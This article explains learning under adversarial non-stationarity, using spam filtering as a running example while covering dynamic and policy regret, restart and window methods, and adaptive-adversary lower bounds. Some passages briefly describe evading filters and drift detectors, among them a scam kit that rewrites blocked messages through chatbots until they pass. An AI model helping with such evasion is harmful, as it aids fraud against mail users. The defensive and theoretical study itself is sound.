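# Adversarial non-stationarity: learning policies in environments that adapt against them

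## How an environment can change under a learning policy

Adversarial non-stationarity is change in a learning system's environment caused by other people or programs adapting against it. Most machine-learning methods assume that the process generating their data stays the same between training and use. That assumption often fails in security, commerce and online platforms, where people learn how a system behaves and adjust to it. Work on the problem comes from reinforcement learning, game theory, online learning and computer security, which do not share a vocabulary.

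Spam filtering illustrates the whole process. Suppose a mail provider retrains its filter every Monday on the previous week's mail. The provider *deploys* the new filter, which at first catches most junk because Monday's spam resembles last week's. Both sides then *observe* the results. Spammers send test messages to their own accounts to see which ones arrive, while the provider collects complaints from its users. The spammers *respond*. If messages containing "cheap" no longer get through, they write "che4p", an example from *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014). The next Monday, the provider *updates* the filter on a week of mail full of "che4p", a spelling the spammers adopted to evade the previous filter, and they start looking for another.

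Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* describes how early spammers and filters adapted to each other. The first spam had subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", which simple rules caught. When mail programs began scanning message bodies for words like "viagra", spammers broke up the words with punctuation or invisible formatting code. Some filters then stripped out the punctuation and counted it as further evidence of spam. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), spammers moved their text into attached images in 2005. Filter designers responded by fingerprinting known spam images and using software to read the text in pictures. Spammers then added random noise to defeat that software, and designers trained classifiers on the images' visual features instead.

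Much of the adaptation between spam filters and scammers is now automated. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* describes a language model, trained on phishing, malware and spam, that reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than Gmail's defences did before. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a $6,000 kit for scammers that tests messages against spam filters and rewrites the blocked ones until they pass.

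### Decision processes and Markov games

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. The spam filter's actions are delivering a message and quarantining it. A *reward* is a number that scores the outcome of an action. Fawcett supposes that losing a legitimate message is about ten times as bad as letting spam through, so a designer might set those rewards at −10 and −1, with 0 for a correct decision.

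The standard model of such an agent is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P$, rewards $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. $P(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ comes next when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. If $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ chooses $a$ in $s$, the value of the policy from that state is

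$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')\Big].$$

Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, call stationarity the key assumption of the model, meaning that $P$ and $R$ do not change over time. Stationarity lets a learner treat past experience as evidence about the future. Proofs that single-agent algorithms converge on an optimal policy, one with the highest value in every state, also depend on it.

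A *Markov game* adds other players. The next state and the rewards now depend on everyone's actions together, so with one opponent the transitions become $P(s'|s,a,b)$, where $b$ is the opponent's action. Let the spammers choose $b$ by a policy $\mu(b|s)$. The filter controls only its own action, and the transitions it meets are an average over theirs:

$$P_{\mu}(s'|s,a)=\sum_b \mu(b|s)\,P(s'|s,a,b).$$

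While $\mu$ stays constant, this average is a fixed $P$. The spammers are then an ordinary part of the environment, and Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that single-agent algorithms suffice. $P$ is no longer fixed once $\mu$ depends on the filter. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) describe this case in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. Other actors watch the deployed policy and adapt, so the transitions that the agent experiences come to depend on its own policy, which they write as $P_{\pi}(s'|s,a)\neq P(s'|s,a)$.

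Suppose half of all incoming mail is spam. While the filter ignores the word "cheap", spammers disguise it in 10 per cent of their messages, so the chance that the next message is disguised spam is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Once the filter blocks the plain spelling, they disguise it in 80 per cent, and the chance rises to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The game is the same in both weeks, since any given pair of actions still leads to the same results. Only $\mu$ has changed, and this changes the average reward for quarantining messages that contain "cheap".

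*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states formally that an agent's expected return may change even when its policy and the game both stay fixed, because the other players have updated their policies. The policy the agent should learn also changes, since the best policy in a Markov game is a best response to what the others are doing at the time, whereas an MDP has a fixed optimal policy. Researchers call this the moving target problem, and according to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), it grows more pronounced the less the agents know about each other's policies.

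### Three kinds of change

*Exogenous drift* is change that would have happened whatever the policy did. For example, Fawcett found that the word "christmas" surged in spam late in the year, as it presumably does every year, and that one type of fraudulent message declined quickly after the police arrested the people behind it.

*Endogenous non-stationarity* is change that others cause by responding to the deployed policy, whether or not they are hostile to it. Trivedi and colleagues give the example of students who reorganise how they study around an AI tutor, so that the population of learners differs from the one the tutor was designed for. Institutions and other algorithms also respond, for example when a personnel department rewrites its procedures around a screening tool. Trivedi and colleagues also argue that exploiting past regularities more heavily makes them disappear faster.

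*Adversarial non-stationarity* is endogenous change caused by parties who adapt against the policy's objective. The spammers who write "che4p" are a clear example.

Real systems usually face both changes that the policy causes and changes that it doesn't. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), who argue in *Position* for letting deployed systems keep learning, describe the ride-hailing company Lyft. Its matching algorithm moves a driver across the city with every assignment, which alters the next set of possible matches. Demand also varies with the hour and the season.

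The right response to a change depends on its cause. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that does one job a day. It earns 8 by walking and 10 by running, but running wears out the motors and lowers the next day's return for both gaits. Suppose each run lowers both returns by 5 per cent. A learner that attributes the decline to outside causes compares the two gaits each morning, finds running 25 per cent better, and runs again. By the sixth day it earns about 7.7, less than the 8 that a robot which had always walked would still earn. By the eleventh day its total has also fallen behind, at about 86 against 88. No other party responds in this example, so the wear is not endogenous in the sense above. But a provider that treats "che4p" as a passing fashion in spelling makes the same error,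 and will keep making the updates that produce the next disguise.

The phrase "adversarial non-stationarity" has no settled definition. The closest is the definition of "adversarial drift" in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018). This drift affects only the malicious samples, depends on which classifier the defender has deployed, and is meant to subvert that classifier. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) uses almost the same term for a different problem, in which an attacker injects false data that imitates a change in the world, so that the learner adapts to a shift that never happened or is slow to adapt to a real one.

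Learning theorists use "adversarial" even more loosely, for quantities that may vary arbitrarily, without following a probability law and perhaps without an enemy controlling them. *Near-Optimal Dynamic Regret for Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs* (2024) separates non-stationary "stochastic" MDPs from non-stationary "adversarial" ones on this basis. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) observes that the classical work on adversarial MDPs lets the losses vary from episode to episode but almost always keeps the transitions fixed. Opponents that respond to the policy make the transitions change, so a theorem about "adversarial MDPs" may be less applicable to a spam filter than its name suggests.

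The definition used here is wider than Sethi and Kantardzic's because the opponent need not be malicious. A party only has to adapt, for its own gain, in a way that works against the policy's purpose. Fawcett mentions shoppers who learned to game online pricing schemes, and "shop bots" that collected merchants' prices, which the merchants then tried to hide. A shopper who wants a discount wishes the merchant no harm, yet the pricing policy faces the same loop as the filter. Motive would also be hard to use as a criterion in practice, because a system's records show what people did and seldom why. The harder cases depend on what the policy is for. A job applicant who stuffs a CV with words that a screening program rewards is adapting against it, while one who learns the skill the program looks for is also responding to the policy but helps it do its job.

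### Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

Online learning, the branch of theory that studies decisions made round after round, calls whoever or whatever sets the learner's losses the *adversary*. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, sort adversaries by what their choices may depend on. In round $t$ the learner picks an action $x_t$ and suffers a loss $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ between 0 and 1, which may depend on everything the learner has done so far. An *oblivious* adversary is one whose losses ignore the past actions:

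$$f_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},x_t)=f_t(x'_1,\dots,x'_{t-1},x_t)$$

for every pair of histories. An *adaptive* adversary is free of this restriction. A spammer who wrote a whole year's messages in January would be oblivious, however nasty the messages. The kit that rewrites blocked mail is adaptive. Neither word describes intent or speed: an oblivious opponent can change its behaviour abruptly from one round to the next, and an adaptive one may respond in ways that happen to help the learner.

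The usual measure of success is *external regret*, the learner's shortfall against the best fixed choice with the opponent's actual moves held unchanged. Against an oblivious adversary, whose losses depend only on the current action, it is

$$\text{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(x_t)-\min_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(y).$$

Suppose the mail provider can run either a text rule or an image rule. It starts with the text rule, then each week uses whichever rule would have done better on the previous week's mail. The invented figures below are spam messages per hundred that reach users (dividing by 100 puts them on the scale from 0 to 1).

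| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text rule | 1 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 17 |
| Image rule | 5 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 18 |
| Provider's choice | 1 (text) | 6 (text) | 6 (image) | 7 (text) | 4 (image) | 24 |

The best fixed rule lets through 17, so the provider's external regret is 24 − 17 = 7. The provider would have done better by picking either rule and sticking with it. Good algorithms keep regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. They need no assumption about the probabilities behind the losses.

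The meaning of the 7 depends on whether the spammers were reacting to the filter. If they were oblivious, the provider would have saved seven messages per hundred over the five weeks by keeping the text rule. But the same table could come from spammers who had worked out how the provider updates its rule and each week sent whatever that week's rule would miss. Had the provider kept the text rule, these spammers would have gone on sending images from the second week. The losses might then have been 1, 6, 7, 7 and 7, a total of 28, which is worse than the provider's actual result even though the text rule looks better in the table.

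Arora and colleagues trace the fault to the comparison itself. Against an adaptive adversary, the formula compares the learner's loss with $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},y)$, the loss the learner would have had by playing $y$ while the opponent still reacted to the actions the learner really took. They also show how an algorithm could exploit this. Suppose the opponent responds to one particular action by giving every option a loss of 1 in the next round. An algorithm that keeps repeating this action then loses 1 every round, but so does every alternative in the comparison, so its regret stops growing. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that external regret has no natural interpretation when the adversary is adaptive. Arora and colleagues propose *policy regret* instead, which accounts for how the opponent would have responded to the alternative.

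### Retrained weights and growing memory

The provider in these examples updates its filter by retraining, which changes the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Many reinforcement-learning systems are not retrained once they are in use. Behdin and colleagues call this common practice "train-then-fix": engineers train a policy at length, as with the Go program AlphaGo, and freeze it before use. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day, is an exception. Its developers retrain it on users' reactions every one and a half to two hours. Behdin and colleagues report that the system ended up making 21 per cent fewer suggestions, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate.

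An agent with memory can change its behaviour even while its weights stay frozen. A language-model agent acts on its *context*, the text currently in front of it, which may include earlier messages and notes it saved from previous tasks. As these accumulate, the agent may respond differently to the same new message, although the rule that maps its full history to an action stays the same. Tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, is a simple parallel from game theory. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues class it as stationary, although an opponent can make it cooperate or defect at will.

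Some systems change through both retraining and memory. *EvoMail* (2025), a design for a spam-defence agent, trains its classifier against a "red team" program that generates evasive messages, and it also stores past emails with the labels it gave them. The red team program gets a higher reward for messages that are very different from all the stored emails. The operator chooses when to retrain and can restore the old weights, whereas memory may change with every message the agent reads, including those an opponent wrote.

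## Tracking change that does not depend on the policy

Learning theory has good methods for an environment that changes without reacting to the learner, as when the spammer writes a whole year's messages in January. Most of these methods come from work on the *multi-armed bandit*, a decision problem without states. The learner picks one of $K$ options in each of $T$ rounds and sees a noisy reward for that option only. The provider faces a two-option bandit if it chooses between the text rule and the image rule each week and sees only how the chosen rule performed.

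### Dynamic regret and the variation budget

External regret compares the learner with the best fixed option, a weak standard when the best option keeps changing. *Dynamic regret* compares it with the best option in every round. If $\mu_t^k$ is the expected reward of option $k$ in round $t$, and $a_t$ is the learner's choice, then

$$\text{DReg}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_k \mu_t^k-\mu_t^{a_t}\Big).$$

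In the five-week table above, choosing the better rule each week would have let through 1, 2, 2, 1 and 1 spam messages per hundred, a total of 7. The provider let through 24, so its dynamic regret is 17, compared with an external regret of 7.

No learner can keep dynamic regret low if rewards may change without limit. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, therefore cap the total change with a *variation budget* $V$:

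$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_k\big|\mu_{t+1}^k-\mu_t^k\big|\le V.$$

Each term is the largest change in any option's expected reward from one round to the next. If the figures in the spam table were expected values, these changes would be 5, 4, 5 and 6 messages per hundred, so the five weeks would use up a budget of 0.20. The cap applies only to the total, so the same budget allows a slow drift over the whole run or a burst of large changes followed by stability.

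### Windows, restarts and change detection

A learner that averages over a long history gets estimates with little noise, but they partly reflect conditions that have since changed. Using a shorter history makes the estimates more current but noisier. Every method for tracking change has to make this trade-off.

A *sliding window* keeps only the last $w$ rounds of data. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, combine it with a standard exploration rule that chooses the option with the highest upper confidence bound (its estimated reward plus a margin for uncertainty). The margin is large for options with little recent data, so the learner keeps retrying them.

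The total loss of reward has two parts, one from outdated data and one from noise. Any change in the rewards distorts the estimates for $w$ rounds, until the old data leave the window, so the loss from outdated data is about $wV$ over the run. Noise in an average of $w$ observations is of order $1/\sqrt{w}$, so the loss from noise is about $T/\sqrt{w}$ over $T$ rounds. The two losses are equal when $w=(T/V)^{2/3}$, and each is then $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. For a run of a million rounds, leaving out constants and the number of options, the losses are as follows.

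| Window | Cost when V = 8 (outdated data + noise) | Cost when V = 1,000 (outdated data + noise) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 rounds | 20,000 + 20,000 | 2,500,000 + 20,000 |
| 100 rounds | 800 + 100,000 | 100,000 + 100,000 |

The right window for $V=8$ is 2,500 rounds, which gives a loss of order 20,000. For $V=1{,}000$, where the environment changes faster, it is 100 rounds, and the loss is of order 100,000. Using the 2,500-round window for $V=1{,}000$ gives a bound of 2.5 million, which is useless because a learner with rewards between 0 and 1 can't lose more than a million.

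*Scheduled restarts* are a cruder method in which the learner runs an algorithm for stationary problems, discards its data after a set number of rounds, and begins again. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, prove that this achieves the same rate if restarts are about $(T/V)^{2/3}$ rounds apart, adjusted for the number of options. They also note that losses pile up just after each restart, when the learner has no data. A window avoids this, as does *discounting*, which gives older observations gradually less weight. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, extend scheduled restarts to Markov decision processes whose rewards and transitions both change.

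The constants in Wei and Srivastava's proof matter more than the formula suggests. With two options and $V=8$, they give an upper bound of 1.3 million on the loss over a million rounds, again more than the learner could possibly lose. The algorithm may do far better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that for a run of this length.

*Restarting on detection*, in which the learner starts afresh when it detects a change, suits environments that stay the same for long stretches and then jump. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) combines a stationary bandit algorithm, a statistical test for change that triggers the restarts, and a schedule of forced exploration. Without forced exploration, the learner could miss an improvement in an option it has stopped trying. The method beat its competitors in nine kinds of bandit problem, and *DARLING* (2026)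 extends the approach to reinforcement learning.

Detecting changes can greatly reduce the loss when changes are few. If $L$ is the number of stretches without change, the best achievable rate is $\sqrt{LT}$. Eight jumps of size 1 use a budget of 8 and create nine stretches, so the loss is of order 3,000 instead of 20,000.

### Why the rate cannot be improved

Besbes and colleagues prove that every learner's worst-case regret is at least of order $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Their proof divides the run into blocks of $\tau$ rounds. In each block, one option, drawn at random, has an expected reward of $1/2+\varepsilon$ and all the others have $1/2$. Each block uses a new independent draw, so what the learner observed in earlier blocks doesn't help it find the better option.

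Choosing $\varepsilon$ to be about $1/\sqrt{\tau}$, roughly the size of the noise in an average of $\tau$ observations, prevents the learner from reliably identifying the good option before the block ends. The learner then loses about $\varepsilon\tau=\sqrt{\tau}$ per block, or $T/\sqrt{\tau}$ over $T/\tau$ blocks. The changes between blocks use about $\varepsilon T/\tau=T/\tau^{3/2}$ of the budget $V$, so the shortest blocks it allows have $\tau=(T/V)^{2/3}$, and the total loss is $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

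With $T=1{,}000{,}000$ and $V=8$, there are 400 blocks of 2,500 rounds. The good option is better by 0.02, and the learner loses about 50 per block, or 20,000 in all. With $V=1{,}000$, there are 10,000 blocks of 100 rounds. The good option is better by 0.1, and the learner loses about 10 per block, or 100,000 in all, which is a tenth of a point per round. If the run gets longer and $V$ stays at a thousandth of $T$, the loss per round stays the same. Regret that grows in proportion to $T$ in this way is called *linear*, and it means that collecting more data does not reduce the learner's average loss per round.

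The environment in this proof draws its blocks independently of the learner's past actions, so a learner can do this badly even when the change does not depend on its policy.

### When the budget is unknown

A provider can hardly know in January how much spam will change by December. Wang (2022), in *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback*, warns that restarting on a schedule based on the wrong $V$ can lead to linear regret, as in the table's upper right corner. Cheung and colleagues use a second bandit algorithm to choose the window length for each block, based on the rewards each length yields. The regret is then about $V^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, or 53,000 for $V=8$ and 178,000 for $V=1{,}000$.

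Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, remove this extra cost, up to logarithmic factors. Their method, MASTER, is a "black box" in the sense that it can wrap around many existing algorithms without changing how they learn. The algorithm inside must produce, each round, an optimistic estimate of the best reward available. MASTER then proceeds as follows:

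1. It divides time into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, doubling as long as it detects no change.
2. Within each block it schedules copies of the algorithm with different lifespans. One copy always spans the whole block. Shorter copies start at random, so in a block of 1,024 rounds a four-round copy would typically begin at one in sixteen of its possible starting points.
3. In each round the shortest scheduled copy acts and learns while the others pause. A new copy has no old data, so it explores options that a longer-running copy may have given up on. Short copies pick up large changes quickly, and longer ones pick up smaller changes.
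4. Two tests look for change. One checks whether a copy that has just finished earned clearly more than the lowest optimistic estimate in the block, which suggests that some option has improved. The other checks whether recent rewards have fallen clearly below the estimates, which suggests that things have got worse.
5. If either test detects a change, MASTER discards everything and returns to the shortest block.

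The resulting dynamic regret is of order $\sqrt{LT}$ or $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\sqrt{T}$, whichever is smaller, and achieving it does not require knowing $L$ or $V$ in advance. Wei and Luo proved this for several kinds of bandit and for Markov decision processes with fixed-length episodes.

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, found that the tests' safety margins are so wide that neither can detect a change in a run shorter than 1.24 billion rounds. In shorter runs, MASTER only restarts at random. Its regret bound exceeds the worst possible loss until about $4\times10^{14}$ rounds. If each of Cursor Tab's 400 million daily requests counted as a round, the system would pass the first threshold in about three days and the second in about 2,700 years. In simulations, restarts triggered by conventional change detection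 consistently did better than MASTER.

*Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Xiaojin Zhang, 2026) gives a more precise account of how much a learner loses by not knowing how much the rewards will change. It studies rewards without noise. If the rewards are guaranteed not to change, the learner can try every option once and stop exploring, but without that guarantee it has to keep checking. Suppose the worse of two options may become the better one at an unknown moment. If the learner checks it 10 times in a million rounds, it loses little reward but takes about 100,000 rounds to notice the change. With 1,000 checks, it takes about 1,000 rounds. Zhang proves that no single policy can match the best known-budget rate for every budget, and that the policy's worst-case loss exceeds that rate by a factor that grows at least as fast as $(T/K)^{1/4}$. This is consistent with Wei and Luo's bound,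 which already includes a $\sqrt{T}$ term that covers the loss from checking.

Mengxiao Zhang (2026), in *Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary*, compares the learner with the best sequence of options that switches at most $S$ times. One algorithm achieves the best rate for every $S$ without knowing $S$ in advance, up to logarithmic factors. It starts with a learner that adapts slowly, runs side tests over periods of many lengths to see whether some option would have done better, and doubles the learner's rate of adaptation when enough evidence of this accumulates. The logarithmic factor is $\log^4 T$, or about 36,000 for a million rounds, so this guarantee too is for very long runs. It also requires an oblivious adversary.

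### What fails against a hostile environment

Wei and Luo assume that all reward functions are set before the first round, and Cheung and colleagues also assume this kind of "oblivious" adversary. Spammers violate that assumption when they watch the filter and adapt to it.

Adaptive opponents also set their own variation budget. Besbes and colleagues say that the budget "limits the power of nature", but nothing comparable limits a scammer with a kit that rewrites each message as soon as a filter blocks it. If the opponent can shift the rewards by 0.1 every hundred rounds, the variation over a million rounds can reach 1,000. If it can reverse them every round, $V$ is close to $T$, the recommended window shrinks to about one round, and the learner has almost nothing to learn from. Mao and colleagues apply their restarts to a game against another player, but only when that player is a "slowly-changing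 opponent". The guarantee is useful there because something, perhaps the cost of new tools, keeps the opponent slow.

An adversary can do damage with only a few changes if it chooses when to make them. Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, construct an example with one safe option and several uncertain ones. The safe option might lose 0.465 per round on average, the best uncertain option 0.460 and the rest 0.500. The adversary counts how often the learner tries the uncertain options. Once the learner has tried them just enough to find the best one, the adversary picks a new best option at random. A learner that searches therefore takes extra losses while searching and never benefits from what it finds. A learner that stays with the safe option may miss a better one for most of the run. Announcing each switch to the learner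 doesn't solve the problem. Marinov and Zimmert conclude that adapting to an unknown number of switches is "hopeless" when their timing depends on the learner's actions.

*Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (Qian and Wei, 2026) shows how much the timing of changes alone can affect regret. One option always loses 0.5, while the other usually loses 1 but has occasional periods when it loses 0. An oblivious adversary sets these good periods in advance, whereas an adaptive one places them where the learner is least likely to look and ends each one as soon as the learner finds it. In a million rounds divided into 1,000 stretches, a learner facing the oblivious adversary can keep external regret to about 1,000 and dynamic regret to about 32,000 at the same time, ignoring constant factors. Against the adaptive adversary, either external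 regret reaches about 5,600 or dynamic regret reaches about 178,000.

Change detection gives an opponent something else to exploit. Sethi and Kantardzic point out that most drift detectors treat drift as independent of the deployed classifier, which leaves the detectors open to manipulation. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) constructs data streams that change without triggering commonly used detectors. The lower-bound proof suggests that some such gap will always exist, since a shift of 0.02 that lasts 2,500 rounds is hard to tell from noise. An attacker can also cause false alarms, which Korycki and Krawczyk warn may use up scarce human labels. Each unnecessary restart also throws away good data.

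Better statistics can't fully separate real change from corrupted data. Qian and Wei observe that a stable environment with a few bursts of corrupted data "looks exactly the same" as one that really changes and changes back. Yet a learner should keep its old data in the first case and discard it in the second. The same ambiguity arises in intrusion detection, where a new pattern of network traffic may come from an attacker or a software update.

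Dynamic regret has the same flaw as external regret against an opponent that reacts, because it takes the opponent's actual moves as given. The provider's dynamic regret of 17 is relative to running the text, image, text, image and text rules in turn, but spammers who watch the filter would have sent different mail in response to that sequence. In Arora and colleagues' example of an opponent that punishes one action, the dynamic regret of a learner that keeps repeating that action also stops growing.

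## Learning against an opponent that remembers

A learner can achieve low external or dynamic regret by provoking its opponent. Arora and colleagues say that an algorithm that keeps repeating the punished action in their example is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". Suppose it repeats that action for 1,000 rounds, when playing a second action throughout would have led to a loss of 0.2 per round. The learner loses about 1,000 instead of 200, yet its external regret never exceeds 1.

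### Policy regret

*Policy regret* compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost by playing one action from the start, with the opponent responding to that action instead:

$$\text{PolicyRegret}_T=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)\Big]-\min_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

$\mathbb{E}$ averages over any random choices the learner makes. In the second sum, $y$ replaces every action in the history, whereas external regret replaces only the current one. The two measures are equal when the adversary is oblivious, because the losses then don't depend on the learner's earlier actions.

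The learner that provokes its opponent has a policy regret of about 800. For the mail provider in the five-week example, policy regret is instead lower than external regret, which was 7. The provider let through a total of 24 spam messages per hundred. If it had kept the text rule, the spammers would have reacted and it would have let through 28. Suppose that keeping the image rule would have let through 29. The provider's policy regret is then 24 − 28 = −4, so switching between the rules was better than keeping either one.

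Policy regret is harder to measure than external regret. A provider can calculate its external regret by rerunning each rule on the mail it received. To calculate policy regret, it needs to know what spammers would have sent if they had faced only the image rule for five weeks. Its records don't contain that mail, so it has to estimate how the spammers would have behaved or run the experiment.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* shows that policy regret and external regret can conflict. In its example, a player who took the same action in the previous two rounds earns 1/2 for repeating it and 1 for switching. If the previous two actions differed, the player earns 0 whatever it does. Each payoff of 1 is therefore followed by a 0, so no strategy can average more than 1/2. A player who always repeats the same action achieves that average and has no policy regret. Yet its external regret over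 a million rounds is about 500,000, because switching would have earned 1 instead of 1/2 in any single round.

The same paper proves that low external regret does imply low policy regret when both sides use *stable* learning algorithms. An algorithm is stable if changing the other side's last $m$ moves would only slightly change its choices. For common algorithms, these changes add up to about $m\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, or 10,000 if $m$ is 10 and $T$ is a million. External regret holds the opponent's moves fixed, which does little harm here because the learner's recent moves barely affect them. A spammer who rewrites a message as soon as a filter blocks it is not stable.

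### An opponent that never forgets

Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive opponent. Suppose there are two options. Even if the learner chooses at random, at least one option has a probability of at least 1/2 of being chosen first. The opponent knows the learner's algorithm, though not the result of the random draw, so it can identify such an option and penalize the learner for starting with it. Both options have a loss of 0 in the first round. In every later round, both have a loss of 1 if the learner started with the penalized option, and 0 if it started with the other.

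Over a million rounds, the learner's expected loss is at least about 500,000. Playing the other option throughout would have incurred no loss, so the policy regret is also at least about 500,000, and it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. External regret is zero because both options incur the same loss in every round.

The learner can't recover because nothing it does after the first round has any effect. A mail provider would face a similar problem if it returned an error message for every nonexistent address during its first week. Spammers could infer which addresses were real, and they would still have that list however good the later filters were.

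An opponent can also defeat a particular algorithm by simulating it. EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm, keeps a probability for each option and raises the probabilities of options that have done well. Arora and colleagues describe an opponent that runs a copy of EXP3 and sets each option's loss equal to its current probability in the copy. Options that EXP3 favours get higher losses, so the probabilities even out, and with two options the learner loses about 0.5 per round. Sticking to one option would have worked much better, because the copy would have lowered that option's probability after each loss, which would have reduced the loss in later rounds.

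### Holding one action for a block

Learning becomes possible again if the opponent's memory is limited. Arora and colleagues call an adversary *$m$-memory-bounded* if the loss depends only on the learner's current action and its previous $m$ actions. An oblivious adversary has $m=0$. An adversary that adds a fixed penalty for changing action has $m=1$, because the loss depends on whether the current action matches the last one.

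Their remedy, *mini-batching*, wraps around an existing bandit algorithm:

1. The algorithm chooses an action.
2. The learner plays this action for a block of $\tau$ rounds without updating the algorithm.
3. At the end of the block, the learner gives the algorithm the average loss over the block, as if it were the loss from a single round.
4. The algorithm updates and chooses the action for the next block.

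After the first $m$ rounds of a block, the opponent remembers only the current action, so it behaves as if the learner had always played that action. Policy regret is defined in terms of this behaviour.

The regret has two main parts. The first comes from the bandit algorithm, and for a good algorithm it is about $\sqrt{J}$ over $J$ decisions. Here the algorithm makes $T/\tau$ decisions and each one lasts $\tau$ rounds, so this part is about $\tau\sqrt{T/\tau}=\sqrt{T\tau}$. The second part comes from the first $m$ rounds of each block, when the opponent is still reacting to the previous action. This adds at most $m$ per block, or $mT/\tau$ in all. For a million rounds and $m=1$, leaving out constants, the two parts are as follows.

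| Block length | Regret from learning | Regret from the opponent's memory |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 3,200 | 100,000 |
| 100 rounds | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 rounds | 32,000 | 1,000 |

The best block length is of order $T^{1/3}$, here 100 rounds, and the regret is of order $T^{2/3}$, or 10,000. The average regret per round is then about 0.01, and it shrinks as the run gets longer.

For EXP3 with two options, the main term of Arora and colleagues' bound is about 43,000 when $m=1$ and 235,000 when $m=10$. At $m=46$ it passes a million, the most the learner could lose, so the bound guarantees nothing. The learner can use the method without knowing $m$, but if it does know $m$, it can leave the first $m$ rounds of each block out of the average and choose a better block length. For one class of problems, Arora and colleagues prove that the regret then grows with the cube root of $m$ instead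 of in proportion to it.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* cites a 2014 proof by Dekel and colleagues that no method can guarantee regret below order $T^{2/3}$ in general, even when the opponent remembers only the previous round and uses that memory only to penalize the learner for changing action. Against an oblivious adversary, the best rate is $\sqrt{T}$. Over a million rounds, a one-round memory therefore raises the unavoidable regret from about 1,000 to about 10,000.

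A learner with low policy regret does nearly as well as the best fixed action would do once the opponent has adapted to it, but that action may still do badly. If spammers can defeat any rule that stays in place, even the best fixed rule may let through a lot of spam. Arora and colleagues extend the method to comparisons with sequences that change action up to $s$ times, where $s$ doesn't grow with the run. This multiplies the regret bound by about $s^{1/3}$, ignoring a logarithmic factor, so allowing eight changes roughly doubles it. A provider that benefits from changing its rule every week needs a stronger comparison, because the number of changes grows with the run.

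### From actions to whole policies

In a Markov game, the learner chooses a policy for a whole sequence of decisions. Theorists usually divide play into *episodes* of $H$ steps, and each side chooses a policy for each episode.

Even external regret is hard to control in this setting. In *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) ask when a learner can do as well as the best fixed policy would have done against the policies the opponent actually played. They give the example of an opponent who plays rock for the first half of a long rock-paper-scissors match and paper for the second half. A player who chooses at random, the standard safe strategy, breaks even on average, while one who always plays paper wins half the games and draws the rest.

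A learner who sees only the opponent's actions may have regret of order $2^H$, or about a million for episodes of $H = 20$ steps. In the proof, the opponent uses one fixed policy but makes each new state depend on everything that has happened in the episode. The learner then faces a decision problem with hidden information, which can take exponentially many episodes to learn. If the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, the regret over $K$ episodes falls to order $\sqrt{K}$. This bound holds when the learner is compared only with policies that depend on the current state and step.

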